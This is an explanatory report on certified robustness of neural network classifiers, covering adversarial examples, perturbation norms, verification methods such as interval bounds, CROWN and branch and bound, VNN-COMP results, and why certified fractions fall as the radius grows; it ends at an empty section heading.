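# Certified robustness of neural networks: what it measures, why it falls with the perturbation radius, and what it costs in accuracy

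## What does it mean for a network to be certified as locally robust?

Certified robustness is a mathematically proven guarantee that a neural network gives the same answer for every input within a stated distance of a given one. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. A certificate for a photograph of a cat guarantees that no alteration within the stated distance will change the network's answer, whether the alteration comes from a noisy sensor or an attacker, even one using a method nobody has invented yet. Researchers report the share of pictures in a test set that can be certified this way as a measure of the network's robustness.

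### Classifiers and adversarial examples

An image classifier is a function that takes the brightness values of an image's pixels, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and returns a score for each class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so an input is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. Below, F_i(x) is the score of class i at input x, and f(x) is the classifier's answer.

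A very small change to an input can change a network's answer. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to a correctly classified image that would make a network misclassify it. They succeeded on every image they tried, in all the networks they studied, with changes that a viewer can hardly see. AlexNet, a well-known image network of the time, labelled a column of their altered photographs as ostriches. Szegedy and colleagues called such inputs adversarial examples.

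Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1, equal to the full range of pixel values, and the classifier correctly identified about half of the barely legible digits. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. A network can therefore do well on a test with random noise and still have an adversarial example very close to nearly every input.

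Defences followed, and new attacks broke many of them. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that could prove properties of small networks, and Hein and Andriushchenko derived guarantees for individual inputs in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017). Certified defences are training methods that produce networks together with such proofs. The first ones reached conferences in 2018, though one of them, *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017), had appeared online the previous November.

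### Norms and balls

A proof of robustness needs an exact definition of a small change to the input. The usual choice is a norm, which assigns a length to the difference between two inputs. Chen and Liu (2022) list the common ones in *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models*. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single value, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean distance, the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and ℓ0 counts how many values changed.

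All inputs within distance ε of x form a ball around x, and ε is the perturbation radius. The ball need not be round, because its shape depends on how distance is measured. For an input with only two values, the ℓ2 ball is a disc, the ℓ∞ ball is a square and the ℓ1 ball is a diamond (Li, Xie and Li, 2020, *SoK*).

A common setting for CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this radius lets all 3,072 values in an image move by up to eight steps at once. With an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, an attacker can instead shift a single colour value by half its range, or spread the change evenly and move every value by about 0.009 of its range, a little over two steps.

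A radius is therefore meaningless without its norm, and a certificate in one norm gives only a weak guarantee in another. A change that moves each of d values by ε has an ℓ2 length of ε√d, or about 1.74 for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) certifies a detector of hostile network traffic in ℓ2 at radii of 0.05 and 0.15. An attacker who may shift every feature by 0.05 can cover an ℓ2 distance of roughly 0.19 to 0.26, which exceeds both radii, so the certificates do not fully protect against that attacker.

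### The definition

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, state the property in the form that most later work uses. A network is locally robust at x with radius ε when

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

Certification is difficult because it must cover every point in the ball, and the ball contains infinitely many. Even if we count only genuine image files, a radius of 8/255 allows up to 17 settings for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 photograph. That gives roughly 10 to the power 3,780 possible images, too many to check one at a time.

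A restatement makes the problem manageable. Let y be the correct class of x, and define the margin at any point x′ as the score of the correct class minus the best score among the others:

m(x′) = F_y(x′) − max over j ≠ y of F_j(x′).

The answer at x′ is correct exactly when the margin m(x′) is positive, so the network is both correct and locally robust at x if the smallest value of m in the ball is above zero. Li and colleagues define verification as the problem of finding this minimum, which replaces a separate check of every point in the ball with a single number. A proof of robustness doesn't need the exact minimum, only a lower bound above zero. For example, proving that the margin never drops below 0.3 is enough, whether the true minimum is 0.3 or 0.9. If the best lower bound that a verifier (the program that attempts the proof) can find is −0.2, the true minimum may still be positive,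 so the bound doesn't settle whether the network is robust.

### A linear example

We can certify a linear classifier by hand. For example, a classifier with two classes and two input values might have a margin of 3x₁ − 4x₂ for the first class. At the input (1, 0.5), the margin is 3 − 2 = 1, so the classifier predicts the first class, which we assume is correct.

A perturbation (δ₁, δ₂) changes the margin by 3δ₁ − 4δ₂, which the attacker wants to make as negative as possible. In the ℓ2 norm, the attacker does this by moving in the direction opposite to the weight vector. That vector has length √(9 + 16) = 5, so a perturbation of length ε lowers the margin by at most 5ε. The smallest margin in the ball is therefore 1 − 5ε, which reaches zero at ε = 1/5. In the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker can change both values by ε independently. Decreasing the first and increasing the second lowers the margin by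 3ε + 4ε = 7ε, so the smallest margin reaches zero at ε = 1/7.

The classifier is locally robust at this input for every ℓ2 radius below 1/5 and every ℓ∞ radius below 1/7. At those radii the two classes tie. The nearest tie point in ℓ2 is (0.88, 0.66), where 3 × 0.88 and 4 × 0.66 both equal 2.64. In ℓ∞ it is (6/7, 9/14). Both points have coordinates between 0 and 1, so requiring images to stay within the legal pixel range does not help the defender here. In other cases it can, because it rules out some of the attacker's options.

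Hein and Andriushchenko give the exact radius of a linear classifier as the margin divided by the dual norm of the weight vector, which is the ℓ2 norm for ℓ2 perturbations and the sum of absolute values for ℓ∞ perturbations. With more than two classes, one computes a radius for each rival class, using the difference between the two classes' weights, and keeps the smallest. Deep networks have no such formula because the weights that effectively act on the input change as the input changes.

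### True radius, certified radius, nearest attack

The linear example gives the true robust radius, which is the distance from the input to the nearest point where the answer changes. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, call it the maximal safe radius. For a deep network, it is usually infeasible to compute exactly, so researchers bound it from above and below.

The certified radius is the largest radius at which a given method can prove robustness. If the method is sound, meaning that it never certifies something false, the certified radius is a lower bound on the true radius, though it can be much smaller. Attacks give an upper bound. An adversarial example at some distance shows that the true radius is no larger than that distance, but a closer example may exist that the attack missed.

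For the linear classifier, we can compute the certified radius, the true radius and the distance to the nearest known attack. Suppose an analyst working in ℓ2 uses the sum of the weight vector's absolute entries, which is 7, instead of its length, which is 5. The sum is never smaller than the length, so the resulting certified radius of 1/7, or about 0.14, is valid but smaller than necessary. Suppose also that the nearest known attack changes only the first value, which it must lower by 1/3, or about 0.33, to erase the margin. The true radius is 0.2, but someone who knew only the other two figures could not tell where between them it lies.

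On a real network, the adversarial examples an attack finds can be fairly close to the minimum possible distance. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) ran a strong attack on a digit classifier with fewer than 100 hidden neurons, using ten images and targeting each of the nine wrong classes in turn. They then used Reluplex to search for the provably closest adversarial example. In the 38 of 90 searches that finished, the attack's examples were at an average ℓ∞ distance of 0.042 from the original images, and the true minimum averaged 0.038. In many instances, though, the closest example was 30 or 40 percent nearer than the attack's best. They chose a small network because verifiers at the time could handle no more than a few hundred neurons.

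When a verifier cannot certify an input, either the network is not robust there or the method is too loose to prove that it is, as Li and colleagues note. A complete verifier will determine which is true if it has enough time, but an incomplete one may never do so. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking* that robustness and certifiability are logically independent. A network may be hard to attack successfully even though there is no practical way to prove it. A linear classifier is trivial to certify, but its certificates are of little use if its margins are small.

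### From single inputs to a score

To describe a whole network, researchers fix a radius and count inputs in a test set. Four counts recur in the literature.

| Measure | An input counts when |
|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | the network classifies the unperturbed input correctly |
| Empirical robust accuracy | the network still classifies it correctly after a stated set of attacks |
| Certified accuracy | the network classifies it correctly and a verifier proves local robustness at radius ε |
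| Certified fraction | a verifier proves local robustness at radius ε, whether or not the answer is correct |

When computed on the same inputs at the same radius, certified accuracy cannot exceed empirical robust accuracy, and empirical robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. The first limit holds because an input with a correct answer and a valid proof survives every attack within the radius, including the attacks used to measure empirical robust accuracy. The second holds because an input that the network gets wrong without any perturbation already counts as an error. The true robust accuracy, which is the share of inputs at which the network is both correct and locally robust, lies between the certified and empirical figures.

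Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, report clean, attacked and certified accuracy for a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255 in ℓ∞. The network classifies 79.21% of clean images correctly and 68.39% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks. The verifier certifies 65.08%. The true robust accuracy therefore lies between 65.08% and 68.39%, and the 3.31-point gap consists of images that AutoAttack did not cause the network to misclassify but the verifier could not certify.

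Melis and colleagues give the same figures for a second network with the same architecture, trained on adversarial examples rather than for certification. Its clean accuracy is 88.67% and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 72.41%, both better than the first network's. They estimate its certified accuracy at about zero, because the verifier certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds. This estimate reflects what the verifier could prove more than how robust the network is. Only the first network comes with a guarantee, but the second's true robust accuracy could be anything up to 72.41%, so we can't tell from these figures which is harder to fool.

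Names for these quantities vary between papers, so anyone comparing papers has to check the definitions. Brau and colleagues write "certified robust accuracy" for what this report calls certified accuracy. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) uses "empirical robust accuracy" for the share of inputs that a verifier has proved robust, which is nearly the opposite of the term's more common meaning.

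### An unchanged answer or a correct one

A more serious difference between the definitions is whether the network's answer must be correct. Katz and colleagues require only that the answer stay the same throughout the ball. *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (Xiao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) and *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) require it to equal the true label. Kwiatkowska and Zhang use both versions in one paper, defining local robustness with the true label and, a few lines later, the maximal safe radius without it.

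An extreme example shows how much certified fraction and certified accuracy can differ. Suppose a classifier outputs "cat" for every input, and is tested on ten classes with equally many pictures in each. Its output never changes, so it is locally robust at every input and at every radius, and its certified fraction is 100%. Its certified accuracy is 10%, no better than guessing, because only one picture in ten shows a cat. Its clean and empirical robust accuracy are also 10%.

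*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing* uses certified accuracy so that a detector that always predicts the majority class does not score well unless it is also correct. This protection depends partly on the balanced classes used here. If nine tenths of the traffic in a test set is harmless, a detector that always answers "harmless" reaches a certified accuracy of 90% at any radius. The baseline for certified accuracy is therefore the share of the most common class.

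For accurate networks, the certified fraction and certified accuracy are nearly equal. The certified fraction is higher by the share of inputs that are certified but misclassified, which cannot exceed the network's error rate. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, count a network as robust on an input if its answer stays the same, whether or not that answer is correct. They train ten networks that differ only in the random seed, try to certify each on 100 test inputs, and average the results to get the mean certified fraction. Their digit classifiers are right on more than 99% of the test set, so few of the certified answers can be wrong. They stopped training a second set of networks, which detect frost in images of the Martian surface, at 84% accuracy, so stable errors could in principle make up a sizeable part of the certified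 fraction for those networks.

According to Brau and colleagues, a certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a network misclassifies x, it makes the same mistake throughout the certified ball. Correctness can be checked only on labelled inputs, which in practice means a test set, so a user of a deployed network gets only the weaker guarantee of stability.

### Why "local"

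Each proof covers one ball around one input. Katz and colleagues list as a drawback of their definition that the property may not hold at unchecked points. The certified share of a test set estimates, with sampling error, the share of new inputs from the same source that would be certified. It is not an estimate for inputs very different from the tested ones, such as photographs from a different kind of camera.

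A useful classifier cannot be locally robust at every input. In *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024) relay Leino and colleagues' argument that unless a network gives the same answer for every input, there is a boundary between answers, and some inputs lie arbitrarily close to it. In the linear example, the same classifier has a margin of 0.03 and an ℓ2 radius of only 0.006 at the input (0.81, 0.6).

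One global definition, proposed by Katz and colleagues, bounds how much any score may differ between any two nearby points in a whole region. To check it, their solver must analyze two copies of the network at once over a much larger set of inputs. In 2017 it could handle networks of several hundred nodes for the local property, but only a few dozen for the global one.

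## How does a verifier prove that no small perturbation changes the answer?

A verifier proves local robustness by finding a positive lower bound on the margin over the whole ball. Verifiers differ in how tight their bounds are and how long they take to compute them. Most use interval bounds, linear relaxation or branch and bound, techniques developed mainly for ReLU networks and ℓ∞ perturbations. Lipschitz constants and randomized smoothing also yield certificates, but both are most effective in the ℓ2 norm (De Palma, 2026, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*).

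A ReLU network alternates between linear layers, which compute weighted sums of their inputs and add constants, and rectified linear units (ReLUs), which convert each result z to max(0, z). A ReLU is active when z is at least zero, so it outputs z, and inactive when z is negative, so it outputs 0. If every ReLU kept the same state throughout the ball, the margin would be a linear function of the input, and we could find its minimum as we did for the linear classifier. Unstable ReLUs, which are active at some points of the ball and inactive at others, make the problem difficult.

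A network with one input and two ReLUs is small enough to verify by hand. Let a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(x − 0.5), and let the margin of the correct class be a − b. At x = 1, a is 1 and b is 0.5, so the margin is 0.5. The margin is the same for every x above 0.5, because a and b grow at the same rate there. Below 0.5, b is zero and the margin equals x, which reaches zero at x = 0. The true robust radius at x = 1 is therefore 1.

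### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a lower and an upper bound on each neuron's value, layer by layer. For an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, each input value x_j starts with the interval from x_j − ε to x_j + ε.

Suppose that the inputs of a linear layer lie between l_j and u_j, and that the layer computes z_i = Σ_j W_ij x_j + c_i. The sum is smallest when every input with a positive weight sits at its lower bound and every input with a negative weight sits at its upper bound:

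lower bound of z_i = Σ_j [max(W_ij, 0) · l_j + min(W_ij, 0) · u_j] + c_i.

Exchanging l_j and u_j gives the upper bound. A ReLU's output never falls as its input rises, so an input interval [l, u] becomes [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. The verifier applies these two rules until it reaches the margin. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice, and De Palma describes IBP as the least computationally demanding of the incomplete verifiers.

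In the small network, for any radius up to 1, a is at least 1 − ε and b is at most 0.5 + ε. The lower bound on the margin is therefore

(1 − ε) − (0.5 + ε) = 0.5 − 2ε,

which is positive only for radii below 0.25, a quarter of the true radius. At ε = 0.4 the bound is −0.3, even though the margin is 0.5 everywhere in the ball. The figure of −0.3 combines the value of a at x = 0.6 with the value of b at x = 1.4, and no single input produces both. Intervals give a range for each neuron but carry no information about how neurons vary together.

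This error can grow with depth. For example, if two values each lie between −1 and 1 and a linear layer rotates the plane by 45 degrees, each output is a sum or difference of the two values divided by √2, so its interval is [−√2, √2]. If the next layer rotates the plane back, the values return to where they started, but their intervals are now [−2, 2]. Ten layers that alternate these rotations widen the intervals by a factor of 32, while the actual range stays the same.

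### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation bounds neurons by linear functions instead of fixed numbers, which preserves the information that two neurons depend on the same input. CROWN is a widely used version. A stable ReLU needs no approximation, because it equals either z or 0 throughout the ball. For an unstable ReLU whose input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, CROWN uses two straight lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), where α can be any number from 0 to 1.

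The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the interval, and the lower line passes through the origin.

To bound the margin, CROWN works backwards from the output. It writes the margin as a weighted sum of the ReLUs in the last hidden layer, then replaces each ReLU with its lower line if its weight is positive and its upper line if its weight is negative. This gives a lower bound on the margin that is linear in the previous layer's outputs. Repeating the step back to the input gives a linear function of the input, w·x + c, that never exceeds the margin in the ball. Its minimum over an ℓ∞ ball around x₀ is w·x₀ + c − ε Σ_j |w_j|, by the same reasoning as for a linear classifier. The values l and u for each ReLU come from an earlier pass that uses either interval arithmetic or CROWN itself.

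In the small network, both ReLUs are stable for radii up to 0.5. CROWN then has a = x and b = x − 0.5, the x cancels, and the bound is exactly 0.5. For larger radii b is unstable. At ε = 0.8, x lies between 0.2 and 1.8, so x − 0.5 lies between −0.3 and 1.3, and the upper line for b is 1.3(x − 0.2)/1.6 = 0.8125(x − 0.2). The margin is therefore at least

x − 0.8125(x − 0.2) = 0.1875x + 0.1625.

This is smallest at x = 0.2, where it equals the true minimum of 0.2. Plain intervals give a lower bound of −1.1 at the same radius. The same calculation gives a bound of 1 − ε for any ε between 0.5 and 1, so linear relaxation certifies every radius below 1.

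The bound isn't always exact. Suppose we add 0.1 to the margin, making it a − b + 0.1. The margin then never drops below 0.1, so the network is robust at every radius. At ε = 1.5, x ranges from −0.5 to 2.5 and both ReLUs are unstable. The lower line for a is αx and the upper line for b is (2/3)(x + 0.5), which gives the bound αx − (2/3)(x + 0.5) + 0.1. The best choice, α = 2/3, gives a bound of about −0.23, so no value of α proves that the network is robust at this radius.

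A real network needs an α for every unstable ReLU. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, but the choice considerably affects how tight the bound is. The verifier α,β-CROWN tunes these values by gradient ascent, as its developers explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a report on a yearly contest between verifiers.

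### Branch and bound

When a bound is too loose to decide whether a network is robust, a verifier can split the problem into smaller cases. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) describes this procedure, called branch and bound, as a loop. The verifier keeps a list of unresolved cases, initially just the whole ball. It takes a case from the list and runs an attack. If the attack finds an input with a different answer, the search ends. Otherwise the verifier computes a lower bound on the margin for that case. If the bound is positive, the case is resolved. If not, the verifier splits the case in two and adds both halves to the list. The network is robust within the ball if the list becomes empty.

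Splitting the input range makes even plain interval bounds much tighter. At ε = 0.4, intervals gave a lower bound of −0.3 on the small network's margin, a − b. Suppose we cut the input range at x = 1. On the left half, from 0.6 to 1, a is at least 0.6 and b is at most 0.5. On the right half, from 1 to 1.4, a is at least 1 and b is at most 0.9. The margin is therefore at least 0.1 on each half, which proves robustness for the whole ball. At ε = 0.8, one cut still gives a bound of −0.3 on each half, but cutting each half again raises the bound to 0.1 on all four pieces.

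Splitting the input works best when a network has few inputs. Halving the range of each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image once would create 2^3072 pieces. Agate, an early-stage tool in the contest, combined intervals with input splitting. On a set of small aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs, it proved 85 of the 139 properties that hold. On a set of image classifiers with 784 or 3,072 inputs, it proved none, while the best tools proved 25.

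For images, verifiers usually split on the states of ReLUs instead, which De Palma and colleagues say works better when there are many inputs. The verifier picks an unstable ReLU and handles its active and inactive states as separate cases. Splitting once, on b, is enough to prove robustness in the example where linear relaxation failed, with margin a − b + 0.1 and ε = 1.5. If b is inactive, the margin is a + 0.1, which is at least 0.1. If b is active, it equals x − 0.5, and since a is never less than x, the margin is at least x − (x − 0.5) + 0.1 = 0.6.

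Once a case fixes the state of every ReLU, the margin is linear on the part of the ball that remains, and linear programming can find its exact minimum there. A network has finitely many ReLUs, so given enough time, the search will always determine whether any perturbation in the ball changes the answer.

The β in α,β-CROWN refers to a method for including the splits in the bound calculation. For instance, if a case assumes that x is at least 0.5, the bound needs to hold only for those x. The program also tightens the bounds with extra constraints called cutting planes, and it calculates the bounds on a graphics processor (GPU).

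Each run of the verifier tests one radius, so finding an input's certified radius takes repeated runs to narrow down the largest radius at which the proof succeeds. Much of the work is the same in each run. If no input with a certain combination of ReLU states changes the answer in one ball, none does in a smaller ball around the same point. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that stores the combinations one run has ruled out and reuses them in later runs. This made verification up to 1.9 times faster across three kinds of task, including the search for a radius.

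### Why the exact problem is hard

With n unstable ReLUs, branch and bound may have to examine all 2^n combinations of their states. Good bounds rule out most of them early, but no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Elsaleh and colleagues note that the verification problem is NP-complete for networks built from piecewise-linear functions such as ReLUs.

This result concerns the problem of deciding whether the ball contains an input that changes the answer. The problem is in the class NP because we can easily check a proposed input by running the network on it. NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class. A fast general algorithm for one of them would give fast algorithms for all the others, and nobody has found one.

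Translating a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a ReLU network shows why verification is hard. In 3-SAT, we are given clauses such as "p is true, or q is true, or r is false", and we must decide whether some assignment of true or false to the variables makes every clause hold. With 1 for true and 0 for false, ReLU(r − p − q) equals 1 when this clause fails and 0 when it holds, and every other clause has a similar ReLU. To penalize values between 0 and 1, we add ReLU(p) − ReLU(2p − 1) for each variable p, which equals the distance from p to the nearer of 0 and 1.

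The margin is the sum of all these terms, and the allowed inputs form the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5 around the point where every variable equals 0.5. This ball contains every possible assignment. The margin is zero at an assignment that satisfies every clause and positive everywhere else. The network is therefore locally robust exactly when the 3-SAT problem has no solution, so a verifier that always finished quickly would solve any 3-SAT problem quickly.

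NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so particular instances can still be easy. Ladner and colleagues describe 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables. The contest uses them to test verifiers on questions with known answers, and four of the tools solved all 100.

### Proved, refuted and unknown

A verifier returns one of three verdicts. "Proved" means that its lower bound on the margin is positive throughout the ball. "Refuted" means that it found a counterexample, an input in the ball with a different answer. "Unknown" means that it found neither a proof nor a counterexample. Contest reports use "unsat" for proved and "sat" for refuted, because the tools check whether any input satisfies a description of a counterexample.

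Branch and bound with ReLU splitting is a complete method, while IBP and CROWN are incomplete on their own. In practice, complete verifiers can also return "unknown", because users set a time limit and the search may reach it before finishing.

The contest organizers check each reported counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no equally simple test for a claimed proof. A tool loses 150 points for a wrong verdict and gains 10 for a correct one. In the longer term, the organizers want tools to produce proofs that others can check, which would also help guard against errors in the verifiers' own arithmetic.

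Researchers who treat "unknown" as "refuted" can get misleading results. De Palma and colleagues look for the pixels that can change a network's answer. The standard method lists a pixel whenever the verifier fails to prove it harmless, whatever the reason. On networks with about 230,000 ReLUs and a limit of 60 seconds per question, this method ran for several hours per image without finding a counterexample, so every pixel on its list was there because the verifier had run out of time. De Palma and colleagues therefore report the unknown pixels separately from those with a counterexample.

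### How large a network can verifiers handle?

The best public evidence on scale comes from VNN-COMP, a contest described by Ladner and colleagues and held every year since 2020. Whoever proposes a set of problems also sets its time limits, which should total no more than six hours, enough for 100 problems at 3.6 minutes each. All tools run on rented machines of equal cost, and most teams choose one with a single 24-gigabyte GPU. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN came first in the 2025 round, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT.

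Thirteen tools entered in 2026, and α,β-CROWN won again. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Many of the problems concern controllers, databases or text classifiers, so the overall rate is a poor guide to performance on image classifiers. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on four sets of image problems and on the collision-avoidance networks.

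| Networks | Parameters | Input values | Time limit per problem | Proved | Refuted | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 seconds | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
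| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Verifiers have become much faster on the collision-avoidance networks, which have 300 neurons each. Verification originally took anywhere from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, PyRAT settled most of these problems in under three seconds.

The number of parameters in a network does not reliably predict how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. But some of these properties allow changes to only one pixel, while others allow changes to all of them, and changing one pixel leaves most of the network's ReLUs stable. The vision transformers are much smaller, with two or three layers and a clean accuracy of about 60%, yet α,β-CROWN left 77 of their 200 problems unresolved at a radius of only 1/255. Besides ReLUs,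 transformers contain several other nonlinear functions, which are harder to bound. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. However, the benchmark's proposers had removed most images with known counterexamples, so the set may not reveal whether a tool reports false proofs.

These rates also depend on how the problems were chosen. For the two sets of residual networks, the proposers left out images that plain CROWN could already certify, so a verifier would do better on an ordinary sample of test images.

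### What a certified fraction measures

A certified fraction depends on both the network and the verifier. In the 2026 contest, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University contributed 60 robustness problems from six image classifiers whose training had included interval bounds. On these problems, α,β-CROWN found 27 proofs, vibecheck 22, NeuralSAT 16 and PyRAT 6. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that uses CROWN with tuned α values but no branching, found none. Kaulen had deliberately chosen many hard cases, so the differences on a full test set would be smaller. The gap was also smaller on a set of malware classifiers, where SuperSimple proved 120 of the 121 properties that α,β-CROWN proved.

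The individual results show that an input without a robustness proof may or may not be vulnerable. For two of the 60 problems, only α,β-CROWN found a proof, after 298 and 481 seconds. Anyone using another tool could not have counted these two robust inputs in the certified fraction. For a different problem, α,β-CROWN reached no verdict, but vibecheck found a counterexample in about four seconds.

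Unknown verdicts can be numerous enough to affect comparisons between networks. Before the contest, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of the six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 reached the limit, using nearly 35 days of computing without a verdict. Two of the networks, both trained for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, differ only in width. The narrower one has a certified accuracy of 66.04%, with 6.58% of images unknown, and the wider one has 60.28%, with 14.33% unknown. Robust accuracy therefore lies between 66.04% and 72.62% for the narrower network and between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wider one. These ranges overlap, so either network could be more robust, although the narrower one is easier to certify.

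Longer time limits would narrow these ranges but require more computation. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) observe in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that verifiers often cannot resolve hard properties with a reasonable amount of computation. The problem is worse for networks trained only on adversarial examples, which De Palma reports that verifiers fail to certify in reasonable time. This is consistent with the near-zero certified accuracy that Melis and colleagues estimated for such a network.

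Two networks can even compute the same function and differ in how easy they are to certify. The contest includes problems from a program called ReluSplitter, which rewrites a network so that its outputs stay the same but some of its stable ReLUs become unstable. We can do something similar to the small network with margin a − b by replacing a with

ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(1 − x) + 1.

This expression equals x, so the margin is unchanged for every x ≥ 0, and the true radius at x = 1 is still 1. However, a was stable for every radius below 1, but both ReLUs that replace it are unstable at any radius. Even with the best choice of α, linear relaxation certifies only radii below 0.75. A verifier that also splits the ball at x = 1 recovers the full radius, because each new ReLU is stable on either side of the split, but it has to solve two cases instead of one.

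## Why does the certified fraction fall as the perturbation radius grows?

A larger ball around an input contains every smaller ball around it, so a network that is robust at the larger radius is also robust at the smaller one. As the radius ε grows, the certified fraction can therefore only fall or stay level. How fast it falls depends on the network, the verifier and the verifier's time limit.

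### Nested balls

If ε₁ < ε₂, every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε₁ also satisfies ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε₂, so a proof for the ε₂ ball also covers the ε₁ ball. Counterexamples carry over from smaller balls to larger ones, since an input at distance 0.005 that changes the answer lies in every ball of radius 0.005 or more. Elsaleh and colleagues prove more generally that whatever is impossible in one set of inputs is also impossible in any subset of it.

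Each input therefore has one switching point, its certified radius R(x). A proof exists at every radius up to R(x) and at none above it. The certified fraction at ε is then

C(ε) = the share of tested inputs with R(x) ≥ ε.

Raising ε can remove inputs from this count but can never add one.

### The certified fraction as a distribution of radii

Suppose that ten inputs have certified radii of 0.002, 0.005, 0.006, 0.007, 0.007, 0.008, 0.008, 0.009, 0.012 and 0.020. Counting the radii that are at least ε gives the certified fraction:

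| ε | Inputs still certified | Certified fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100% |
| 0.004 | 9 | 90% |
| 0.006 | 8 | 80% |
| 0.008 | 5 | 50% |
| 0.010 | 2 | 20% |
| 0.020 | 1 | 10% |
| 0.025 | 0 | 0% |

The curve falls 60 percentage points between 0.006 and 0.010 because six of the ten certified radii are in that range. It falls 10 points between 0.010 and 0.020, which contains only one. With a large test set, the steps blend into a smooth curve whose slope at ε is minus the density of certified radii there, so the curve is steep where many inputs have similar radii. The area under the curve is the average certified radius, which is 0.0084 in this example.

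Certified accuracy follows the same rule, except that misclassified inputs never count, so its curve starts at the clean accuracy instead of 100%. In *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020) show how the two curves converge. They used an incomplete verifier on a small convolutional network that reads handwritten digits with 98.62% accuracy, and tested 100 images that the network classified correctly and 100 that it misclassified.

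| ε | Correctly classified images certified | Misclassified images certified |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 100% | 72% |
| 0.008 | 98% | 34% |
| 0.012 | 92% | 11% |
| 0.016 | 76% | 0% |

The wrong answers lose certification first as the radius grows, presumably because the network tends to make mistakes on images near a boundary between classes. At a radius of 0.016, every certified answer in the sample was correct, so the certified fraction and certified accuracy would be nearly equal.

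*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed treating robustness as a function of ε, and *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends the resulting curve as the main tool for evaluating robustness. *Adversarial Frontiers* estimates the curve with attacks. The true curve lies between an attack-based estimate and a certified curve.

The certified fraction at one radius can be a poor guide to the fraction at other radii. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, measured certified radii for 12 fully connected digit classifiers. At ε = 0.012, one network was provably robust on 100% of the training images it classified correctly, and another on 93%. At ε = 0.04, the first network had fallen to 49% and the second to 66%. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) proves that, for any two separate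 sets of radii, one can construct data and two classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every radius in the first set and the other at every radius in the second.

The curves nevertheless tend to have a similar shape. For 11 of their 12 networks, Bosman and colleagues found radii consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the radii form a bell curve. The evidence is limited, because they used at most 100 images per network, and the statistical test no longer supported a log-normal distribution when they tried 400. Liu and colleagues found radii consistent with an ordinary bell curve for 25 of 34 networks. Both distributions have a single peak, so the certified fraction falls slowly at first, drops steeply around the typical radius and then levels off.

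### Inputs close to a decision boundary

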